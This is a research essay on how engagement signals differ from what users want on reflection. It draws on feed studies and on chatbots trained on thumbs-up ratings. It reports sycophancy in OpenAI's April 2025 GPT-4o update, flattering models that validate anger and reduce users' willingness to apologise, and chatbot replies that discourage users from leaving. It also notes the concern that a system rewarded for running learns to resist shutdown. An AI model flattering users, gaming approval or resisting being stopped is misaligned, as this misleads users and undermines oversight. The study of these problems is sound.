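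A better experiment would let people try both feeds before asking them to compare the two. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) used a suitable design on X. After a week of observation, software in participants' browsers locked them into one timeline and later switched them to the other, with surveys along the way. Each person could then compare two feeds they had used. A platform could run the same design with a month on each feed, asking after a random sample of visits whether the time was well spent. At the end, everyone would choose a feed for the next month.

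If most people chose ranking and had also rated the ranked visits more highly, it would be hard to keep blaming low uptake on menus or impulse. If they chose ranking but had rated the chronological visits more highly, the platform would still have to explain why they went back. It could start by asking them, since some may have had a good reason that ratings of single visits would not capture, such as having missed a friend's news.

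## Whether users value what engagement ranking shows them

Ratings of whole visits are scarce, but researchers have asked people about single posts. They can check the preference gap fairly directly by asking someone whether she wants to see posts like those an algorithm picked for her, then comparing her answers with those she gives about posts picked another way.

### The Twitter timeline audit

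*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports the best test of this kind, which covered just over two weeks in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each participant's algorithmically ranked timeline, keeping them hidden during collection. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the participant's chronological timeline. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. More than half of them did this more than once, which brought the total to 1,730 pairs of timelines.

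The two timelines had little in common. On average, fewer than three of the ten tweets appeared in both. The median ranked tweet was 15 hours old and had 744 likes, while the median chronological one was an hour and a half old and had 39. For each tweet, the survey asked "When you use Twitter, do you want to be shown tweets like" this one, and people could answer yes, no or indifferent:

| Answer | Chronological timeline | Ranked timeline |
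|---|---|---|
| Yes, all tweets | 63% | 65% |
| No, all tweets | 13% | 13% |
| Yes, political tweets | 60% | 56% |
| No, political tweets | 16% | 22% |

Overall, people rated the ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, a statistically significant but tiny difference. But they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Both timelines contained about the same number of political tweets, so people must have rated the ranked non-political tweets slightly higher.

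Twitter's chronological holdout group showed that ranking had a much larger effect on how much people used Twitter than on the share of tweets they wanted. A two-point rise in that share seems too small to explain the difference in use. But the share counts tweets people would merely tolerate along with ones they would love, so the ranked timeline could have had more tweets they would love. Its tweets did make people slightly happier, by 0.12 standard deviations.

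The ranked tweets also made people angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations. Among political tweets, 62% of the ranked ones expressed anger, against 52% of the chronological ones, and 44% attacked the author's political opponents, against 37%. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt somewhat worse about the other political side. Readers judged the tone of the tweets and might have misread it, but the language model GPT-4 labelled the same tweets with similar results.

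The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, wrote about 8% of the tweets in the ranked timeline but less than 1% of those in the chronological one. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had changed its code to promote his posts, which he denied. If the report was right, Twitter may have shown some of the tweets people disliked because of that change rather than because it predicted engagement.

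### A timeline of wanted tweets

The researchers also built two timelines that Twitter didn't offer. One contained the ten tweets each person had rated highest, out of the 18 or so she had seen, with ties broken at random. The other was the same, except that it broke ties in favour of tweets that did not attack political opponents. The audit's supplementary tables allow a comparison of all four:

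| | Chronological | Twitter's ranking | Highest rated | Highest rated, less hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating (−1 = no, 1 = yes) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Anger expressed (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Tweets attacking the author's political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |

The last two timelines were bound to score well because the researchers chose the tweets by their scores, but the size of the increase is still informative. Replacing the chronological timeline with Twitter's ranking raised the average rating by 0.02, while replacing it with the highest-rated tweets raised it by 0.38.

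A platform could not achieve all of that, because it can't ask people about every tweet and has to predict their answers. One platform's predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, Cunningham and colleagues report. As a rough rule, someone who selects posts using an imperfect prediction gets a share of the maximum gain equal to the correlation:

0.2 × 0.38 ≈ 0.08

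On this estimate, even a weak model of people's answers would improve ratings about four times as much as Twitter's ranking did.

The highest-rated timeline, however, contained less hostility than Twitter's ranking almost entirely because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about equally common in both, and people saw fewer tweets from their political opponents. A feed built from users' answers might therefore be more one-sided than their current one. The researchers point out that their pool of tweets was small and that engagement ranking had picked about half of it. A platform choosing from millions of tweets might have found civil ones from opponents that people were glad to read.

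Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem. The resulting timeline had less than half as many attacks as Twitter's and did not show people more tweets from their own side. The rule could not lower ratings, because it only chose between tweets that a person had rated equally. There were many such ties because nearly two-thirds of answers were yes. A finer scale would produce fewer ties, and might show that people liked some of the hostile tweets a little more.

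### Young adults design a news feed

Someone might want each post in a feed but not the feed as a whole, as with ten angry tweets in a row. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, therefore asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who regularly got news from social media to arrange a whole feed.

The study began with a survey in which participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to them as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal news feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources and educational posts than to conspiracy theories and partisan pages, but they did not engage with them more.

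Kim and colleagues counted someone as having a gap if they engaged with a low-quality post but gave that kind of post at most one coin. This is a low bar, because ten coins among eight posts is 1.25 each. A person with no strong views would give most posts one coin, and could then be counted as having a gap after a single like. The researchers wanted to learn how people make sense of the gap, so they excluded the four people who showed none even by this definition. Their sample therefore can't be used to estimate how common the gap is.

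In the main part of the study, an hour-long video interview, participants picked one of three imaginary users: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They described the values that should guide this person's feed, then ranked 15 posts, leaving out any they thought unsuitable. The researchers compared each ranking with the same posts sorted by their engagement on Facebook.

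The researchers compared the feeds using rank-biased overlap, which measures how similar two ordered lists are and gives more weight to items near the top. Participants tended to move popular posts down or remove them, so their feeds overlapped with the engagement order even less than random feeds did. If their values had been unrelated to popularity, the overlap would have been about the same as for random feeds.

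This result depends heavily on the 15 posts, which were the same for everyone. The researchers deliberately included conspiracy theories and hyper-partisan pages, some of which had been very popular. If the posts had been holiday photos and recipes, their popularity might have closely matched how much people valued them. The engagement order also reflected what Facebook users in general had reacted to, so the feed was cruder than one a platform would build for a single person.

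The items at the top of the participants' feeds came from more trustworthy sources than those at the top of the engagement order, according to ratings by NewsGuard, a company that assesses news outlets. The participants' feeds also mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as evenly as the engagement order did. One participant put Fox News and CNN next to each other so that the imaginary user would not keep seeing one kind of content.

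Four participants produced an order closer to the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a company that wants to draw people to its site or keep them there. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, and ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts. Their choices didn't match their values because they lacked information about the sources, not because they acted on impulse, so neither a calmer moment nor a better survey question would have helped.

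The even mix of political views conflicts with the Twitter audit, where using people's own ratings would have reduced what they saw from the other side. The two studies differed in their samples, posts and tasks. The difference in task may matter because the Twitter users were rating posts from their own timelines, while the young adults were deciding what would be good for someone else, and many people make healthier choices for others than for themselves.

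### Platforms that already ask

Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already used surveys about individual posts in their ranking. They ask a small random sample of users whether, for example, a post was worth their time, and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking by predicted engagement together with these surveys and quality scores can keep more people coming back than ranking by predicted engagement alone.

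The evidence on quality scores is the stronger of the two. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook's two-year test of a feed with fewer quality scores showed a similar reversal. Many companies judge changes by tests lasting a week or two, which would have led to the wrong decision in both cases.

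Many workshop participants had found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, and some said the problem was worse for political and health content. The Twitter audit also found its gap in political content. Facebook seems to have reached a similar view by 2021, when it stopped using predicted comments or shares to rank political posts higher in the feed.

Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey-based models was associated with better long-term retention, though others did not. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this, but some has appeared since. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks people watching short videos on Facebook how well a video matches their interests. Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches identified by Meta's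 earlier rules for guessing those interests. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%.

Meta then used the model in ranking and tested it on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Retention also improved, although Meta doesn't say by how much. If engagement came mainly from exploiting impulses that people disown, showing them more of what they said interested them should have reduced it. Some of the preference gap on Facebook apparently came from poor predictions, which Meta can improve without reducing engagement.

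People can regret watching videos that match their interests. A man who can't stop watching car crashes might truthfully give them the top score in a survey about his interests and still wish he had gone to bed. Companies also have a strong incentive to keep the survey questions that raise retention and drop the others, so published successes are likely to come from questions where users' answers align with what benefits the company.

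Users' answers depend heavily on how a survey question is worded. Workshop participants said that "worth your time" is a low bar and that people rarely choose anything below four on five-point scales. YouTube has used a scale that runs up to "absolutely outstanding". Platforms have also tried different wordings until the answers agreed with their existing quality scores. Former Facebook employees said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. Answers to a question chosen this way are weak evidence that users independently share the company's idea of quality.

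### What people want and what they think they should want

Economists have usually trusted what people do more than what they say, partly because people may say what they think they ought to want. Someone might tell a researcher that she doesn't want celebrity feuds in her feed, then read about one an hour later and be content. If most stated preferences are like this, they reflect people's self-image more than what they enjoy, and a feed built from them would bore users.

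The Twitter users' answers don't look like an attempt to seem high-minded. They wanted more than half of the political tweets that the ranking had picked. The tweets they rated highest were a little angrier than those in the chronological timeline, and attacked the other side about as often as the tweets Twitter's ranking picked. People trying to impress a researcher would surely have asked for more tweets from their opponents and fewer attacking them.

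The objection is stronger against the study of young adults, who had to explain each choice aloud to a researcher. Kim and colleagues used imaginary users partly so that participants would not have to defend their own habits. That probably helped people speak freely, but it also invited them to say what a feed should contain, which is what the objection is about. The researchers accept that people might reason differently about their own feeds.

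Another check is whether people's answers predict their behaviour, since answers given purely for show should not. For *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta collected nearly 200,000 responses in 18 countries, asking viewers whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Answers to the third question predicted whether people came back the next day better than answers to the other two did, and better than signals such as likes and watch time. In a 14-day test, using those answers in ranking improved both retention and engagement.

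So people's answers carry some information. But the question that best predicts behaviour is the furthest from measuring endorsement, because it asks people to forecast what they will do. A smoker can correctly forecast that he will buy cigarettes tomorrow without endorsing the habit. An answer that fails to predict behaviour may still be sincere. Someone who scrolls until eleven, says the hour wasn't worth it, and returns the next evening may have meant what she said. Comparing answers with behaviour can expose pure pretence, but it can't separate endorsement from habit.

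A platform could separate them better by giving people what they asked for and then asking again. It would build a feed from each user's answers, let her use it for a month, and see how her judgement changes:

- If she finds the feed dull and asks for the feuds back, her first answers were probably aspirational.
- If she uses the app less but still says that her visits are worth the time, she probably endorsed what she asked for.
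- If she drifts back to the old feed while still calling the new one better, temptation or habit is the likelier explanation.

Popowski and colleagues tested only the first step, with their interview-built feeds, and asked for people's verdict after a single session.

The platform could also test whether people answer differently when their answers have consequences. It might tell a random half of the people it surveys that their answers will decide what they see for the next week, and tell the rest that the answers are only for research. If the first group asked for noticeably lighter posts, some people in the second group were answering to look good. Hiding a post with a button already affects what a user sees. In 2022, Facebook tested a model that predicted dislikes partly from people's use of the small X in the corner of a post. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking with it raised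 "worth your time" survey scores by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. In that test, at least, people's use of the button was consistent with their survey answers.

### Where the gap is large and where it is small

Twitter's ranking mostly picked tweets that users wanted, and they said no to about one in eight. The share was higher for political tweets, at more than one in five, and the platforms' own experience suggests that health content is similar. Anger and alarm attract more reactions on these subjects than on others, and a reaction is weak evidence that someone wants more.

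Ratings of single posts do not capture another kind of gap, however. Someone can want to watch each of 60 videos and still wish she had stopped after 20. Allcott and colleagues measured this kind of excess in their time-limit experiment, and their larger estimate was 31% of use. The gap may therefore lie more in how long people scroll than in which posts they see, at least outside politics. A platform that asked users only about posts would not detect this excess, and using the answers to choose better posts could even increase it, because better posts make it harder to stop scrolling.

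A chronological feed does little to reduce unwanted posts, because people follow accounts rather than individual posts. A user who follows a friend for pictures of her garden also gets her complaints about parking. In the Twitter audit, the chronological timeline contained as many unwanted tweets overall as the ranked one. It did better on political tweets, where the unwanted share was about six percentage points lower, though still 16%. A chronological feed may help some people stop sooner, but partly because it is duller, which also makes the time they wanted to spend on it less enjoyable.

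Someone who turned off ranking on Twitter in 2023 because she was tired of angry political tweets would probably have seen somewhat fewer of them. She would also have seen more headlines from news outlets, and about as many tweets she didn't want. If she then went back to the ranked timeline, she might have been choosing between two sets of unwanted posts, so her choice would be weak evidence of whether she approved of either.

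## What the gap means for AI systems trained on users' behaviour

A chatbot writes its answers instead of selecting other people's posts, but the company that trains it has much the same problem as Twitter had. The company knows a lot about what users do and what they like at first sight, but very little about what they are glad of later. If it trains the chatbot on what it knows, the chatbot can learn to give answers that users like at first but are not glad of later.

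### How chatbots learn from users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that can already produce text and trains it on examples of very good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt several times, reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI chooses the signals and their weights, much as Instagram's staff choose the weights for likes and comments.

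Some signals come from people's judgements. A common method shows someone two answers to the same question and asks which is better. A second model, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score r, so that:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 60% of people pick answer A over answer B, A's score is about 0.4 higher than B's. The score doesn't record why they picked it. A chatbot trained only to maximise the score would write answers like A every time, even though 40% picked B.

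Companies also look at what people do. Before launching a model, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and their patterns of use. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or writing code, provide further evidence because users can accept the work, undo it or take over halfway.

| Signal | What it records | Closest to |
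|---|---|---|
| Return visits, messages sent | Whether someone used the chatbot again | Engagement |
| Thumbs up or down | Whether she liked an answer just after reading it | Momentary approval |
| Choice between two answers | Which one she, or a paid evaluator, liked better on reading both | Momentary approval |
| Keeping or undoing an agent's work | Whether she accepted the result | Endorsement, if she has had time to check it |
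| Rating after acting on the advice | Whether she is glad of it now that she knows how it turned out | Endorsement |

A rating is better evidence of a user's considered preferences than a return visit, because the user is deliberately judging the answer. But users often rate an answer within seconds, before they have checked or used it.

Ratings and return visits can also conflict. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that long waits made people less likely to keep asking a chatbot questions, but had no detectable effect on their votes on answers they had watched being written. People also rated the same answer lower when it appeared all at once than when it appeared gradually. A company that looked only at votes would miss the users it was losing to slow answers, and would mistake some of the animation's effect for quality.

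### An answer that looks worse a week later

Suppose people ask a chatbot what to do about a sister who hasn't repaid a loan. In answer A, the chatbot agrees that she has behaved badly and drafts a sharp message. In answer B, it asks what they want to happen and suggests phoning her first. The company randomly assigns 100 people to each answer. It asks them to rate the answer straight away, and a week later it asks whether they are glad of the advice.

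| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up straight away | 80 | 65 |
| Glad of the advice a week later | 40 | 60 |

Training on the immediate ratings favours answer A. Suppose the company mixes in the later judgements, giving them a weight of d and the immediate ratings a weight of 1 − d:

score of A = 80(1 − d) + 40d = 80 − 40d

score of B = 65(1 − d) + 60d = 65 − 5d

Message B scores higher only if d, the weight given to later judgements, is more than 15/35, or about 43%. A company could therefore collect later judgements, give them a quarter of the weight, and still train its chatbot to write the message that people regret.

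Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain how such a reversal can happen. When users rate advice immediately, they are partly predicting how things will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. A chatbot can therefore earn a higher rating by making the user more optimistic, even if the outcome is no better.

They tested this with two shopping chatbots. They trained one on feedback given at the end of each conversation, and the other on feedback given after a simulated outcome, such as finding out that a television lacked the resolution the customer needed. A language model played the customers during training. Then 200 people used the finished chatbots to look for a product that met a set requirement, and rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met it.

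| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows almost no difference, so a company that looked only at that row would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. But participants saw the outcome within the same session, and the researchers had told them what they needed. Once they learned the facts about the product, they could easily see that the chatbot had misled them. A man who has sent a message to his sister has no such clear evidence of whether he should have sent it.

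### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too much. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also names changes to memory and to the freshness of the training data as possible causes, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of training on ratings.

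The small group of users who tried OpenAI's update in a short test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. It withdrew the update within days and later called the launch the wrong decision.

OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend after the launch, when it recognised the mistake. The episode is therefore not a reason for companies to ignore what users tell them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

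### How people rate flattery

Experiments have since isolated the effect of flattery from the other changes in an update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common flattery is. The 11 leading models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

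The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. After a single conversation, those whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

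Some of that difference may arise because people disliked being told off by the other chatbot. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral answers as agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built one by using a second pass to remove any validating language. They had 500 people talk briefly with unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, then asked which one they would most want to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering one. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful.

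This was an active choice between three options people had just tried, with no default, which is close to the test that would best settle the argument about feeds. But it still falls short of a reflective preference, because each conversation lasted three turns, nobody had yet acted on the advice, and people did not know how the chatbots differed.

They also did not know how weeks of flattery might affect them. In a separate three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference was small, the measure was exploratory, and their mood was no worse. A person could reasonably accept slightly lower satisfaction in return for feeling understood. To test whether people would, researchers could repeat the choice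 after telling a random half of the participants about this result.

### Approval and later regret

Real conversations show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude by whether they might distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgement or lead her to act against her values. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

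The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But the share was well below average where there were signs that people had already acted against their values. In some of these cases, users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The share was above average again where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories.

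So ratings seem to fall when a person notices the damage. The evidence is partly circular, because expressed regret was one of the signs the software looked for, and someone who has just written that she regrets a message is unlikely to click thumbs up. But the ratings from people with false beliefs suggest that later feedback has limits. Asking users again after a week would identify messages they regret, but not conspiracy theories they still believe.

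Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement, and picked the answers that the reward model scored highest. This barely changed the share of answers that took over the user's judgement. This kind of reward model is therefore a safer guide than raw thumbs-up ratings, though it did not correct the problem.

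People's enjoyment of a chatbot and their attachment to it can diverge with repeated use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make it warmer and more personal for some people, and colder and more formal for others. On the first day, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the lead had shrunk to four points. Over the four weeks, people also became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness rose more steeply with the warm versions. Most of the rise, however, came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot.

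A company that trained on first-day ratings would overestimate how much people keep liking a warm chatbot. Tracking return visits wouldn't correct the error, because people may come back out of attachment to a chatbot they now enjoy less. Kirk and colleagues found no difference in how helpful people considered the warm and cold versions, and that judgement stayed stable all month. For this kind of product, asking whether an answer helped may be more reliable than asking whether people liked it.

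### Switches for memory and personalisation

Chatbots have their own versions of the personalisation switch. ChatGPT lets users write custom instructions about how it should respond. Memory features carry information from one conversation to the next. Google added such a feature to its chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and turned it on by default.

Neither Google nor OpenAI appears to have published the share of users who turn memory off. Because memory is on by default, a low share would be as hard to interpret as low uptake of a non-profiled feed. For example, someone who doesn't want a chatbot to bring up her divorce may keep memory on because it also remembers her nut allergy.

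We can't assume that people keep memory on because it gives them better conversations. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind experiment, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a questionnaire for another, and neither for a third. People noticed the personalisation, but they did not find the personalised chatbots more useful or competent, or feel closer to them. Memory may well matter more for practical tasks, which the experiment did not cover.

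In an exploratory count, the number of personal details in users' messages rose faster over the five days in the group with memory, although this group did not report sharing more than other users did. A company that treated such openness as a sign that users were happy with memory would be relying on behaviour they seem not to have noticed.

Turning memory off also doesn't change what the model has already learned from other people's ratings. The flattering chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment kept no record of earlier conversations, yet people felt more and more understood by it. Switching off profiling on a feed removes the predictions about the user, while switching off a chatbot's memory removes the facts about her but leaves its tendency to agree with everyone. Someone who turned memory off because she was tired of flattery would probably see little change.

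The Digital Services Act may not help her either, because an answer that draws on memory may not count as the output of a recommender system under Article 38.

### Why rewarding use makes leaving harder

If 5% of a chatbot's users leave each week, the average user stays for 20 weeks. If the company cuts that to 4%, the average rises to 25 weeks, so total use goes up by a quarter. The company gets the same increase whether people stay because the answers improved or because they couldn't work out how to move their saved history to a rival. Rewarding a system for use therefore also rewards it for making the chatbot hard to leave.

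Designers built the obstacles that the Amsterdam court objected to on Facebook and Instagram, but training could produce similar ones in a chatbot without anyone intending it. For example, some replies to "I should go to bed" may keep people talking by asking another question or sounding hurt. If longer conversations receive a higher reward, training will make those replies more common. Memory adds another obstacle, since the longer someone uses a chatbot, the more she would have to explain to a new one.

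For AI agents, the most important way to opt out is the stop button. An agent that asks permission before each important step gives the user a chance to stop it, so training that treats every interrupted task as a failure discourages asking. AI safety researchers have long worried about a general version of this problem, in which a system that earns reward only while running learns to prevent people from switching it off.

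None of the experiments here shows that a company has trained a chatbot to keep people using it. But Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots made people sadder about ending conversations, and a company that rewarded its chatbot for return visits would have little reason to train it to avoid this. As a precaution, companies could leave return visits and conversation length out of the reward and use them only to spot faults such as slow answers. They could also let people export or delete what a chatbot remembers in as few steps as it took to turn memory on, and check before each launch how the model responds when a user wants to leave.

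### Where the comparison with feeds breaks down

A feed has to infer what someone wants from how she scrolls, whereas a chatbot gets a request in words and, if the request is unclear, can ask whether she wants sympathy or advice. Popowski and colleagues' chatbot had to ask about a whole feed in advance, but an assistant can ask about one problem when it matters, so it needs to guess less than a feed does. Many tasks also have a check that doesn't depend on the user's first impression of the answer, such as whether computer code runs.

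Asking users what they want can influence their answers, as happened in Popowski's interviews. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences through such interactions instead of merely revealing them. If so, a company that measures only whether users got what they asked for can't tell whether a chatbot respected their wishes or changed them.

This also weakens the case for waiting a week. In the shopping experiment, people judged more accurately later because they had learned something outside the conversation. The man with the unpaid loan may also learn something if his sister stops answering his calls. But he might ask the chatbot about that, and it might tell him that her silence proves he was right. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", so he would have little reason to doubt it.

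Chatbots also have no obvious equivalent of newest-first order, which a company can apply to a feed without deciding what users ought to see. Every chatbot's manner, including the neutral one that Ibrahim and colleagues built, results from decisions about training. A company that offered an "off" switch for flattery would therefore have to choose the manner that replaced it.

### Collecting better evidence

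Companies could still learn more by asking users to rate a conversation again later, as well as on the spot. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that does this. It asks for the first rating after someone discusses a decision, such as a purchase or a trip, with a chatbot, and for the second when a related email arrives, on average 44 hours later. In a two-week trial, eight people rated 71 conversations twice. Their trust in the chatbot's answer changed in 40 conversations, falling in 32 of those 40. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned that the employer had repealed it.

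With eight people and several measures, the fall in trust could be due to chance. More awkwardly, the method has to monitor people's email to know when to ask. The research version processes emails on the user's device and asks before sharing any browsing history, but people who dislike being monitored would presumably still refuse to install it, so their views would be missing from data meant to show what users want on reflection. A company could avoid this by asking a random sample of users, on their next visit, whether last week's advice had helped. It would learn less about each case but hear from a wider range of people.

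To make an active choice, people would need more than three turns with each option. A company could let them use a more agreeable version and a more challenging one for two weeks each, tell them plainly how the two differ, and then ask which they want from then on. Many people wouldn't answer, and for them the company could compare opposite defaults, as Goldin and Reck suggest.

A user who turns off a chatbot's memory is deciding what the company may use to work out what she wants. The company should not treat this as a preference for impersonal answers. It should stop using her history and not take her later behaviour as permission to start again, since she may keep asking about her divorce without wanting the chatbot to remember it.

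Custom instructions provide similar evidence in users' own words. If many people write that they want less praise, the default amount is probably also wrong for others who never write instructions. A company could test this by reducing praise for a random group of users and asking them a month later whether the answers had become more or less useful.

### Whether to aim at reflective preferences

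The argument for training on considered judgements is that users still set the standard. The company asks users for their judgement once they have seen the results and gives that answer more weight than their first reaction, rather than deciding for them that flattery is bad. In the shopping experiment, this barely lowered immediate ratings, and far fewer people regretted their decision.

Critics can object that someone has to decide which judgements count as considered, and that in practice it will be the company. A woman who asks for sympathy after a bad day doesn't want a chatbot to criticise her for her own good. Sharma and colleagues accept that people may have a lasting wish to defer to others, and that deferring is not harmful in itself. They also warn that an AI system that replaces the user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering her, however good the intentions. And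 if Infante and colleagues are right that people may have no settled preferences underneath their moods, a company that claims to serve them may be serving its own idea of what a sensible person would want.

The objection that this is paternalistic is strongest when a chatbot overrides a request, and much weaker when a company is choosing a default. Every chatbot needs some default behaviour for users who haven't said what they want, and basing it on what users say a week later is no more paternalistic than basing it on what they click in the first ten seconds. When a user does say what she wants, the chatbot should normally do it. If she asks for sympathy, it can give it without claiming that she was right.

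*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the terms of this dispute. Much work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, assumes that a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. The paper argues that preferences are not basic, because they come from people's values and reasons, most of which a ranking of options leaves out. It proposes that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. We judge doctors in a similar way, and would call one who prescribes antibiotics for every cold a bad doctor, even if the patients were delighted.

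The research on flattery supports this argument in one respect, because the person who loses most from a flattering answer may not be the user. If a man decides he owes his sister no apology, he may be content with that for years, and no survey of his considered preferences will include hers. A standard for good advice could require a chatbot to mention her side. In Cheng and colleagues' exploratory analysis, flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person's side.

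But companies write most standards today. Everyone affected could negotiate them instead, but agreement would be hard to reach, and people would still bring their preferences to the negotiation. It therefore seems better to use standards alongside users' considered judgements than to rely on either alone. Later feedback can show that a standard is making answers worse for the people who rely on them, while standards can protect people whom the feedback leaves out.

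A written standard also needs a test to check that the model meets it. OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April 2025 update. But OpenAI says its pre-launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, so it released the update based on the positive ratings.
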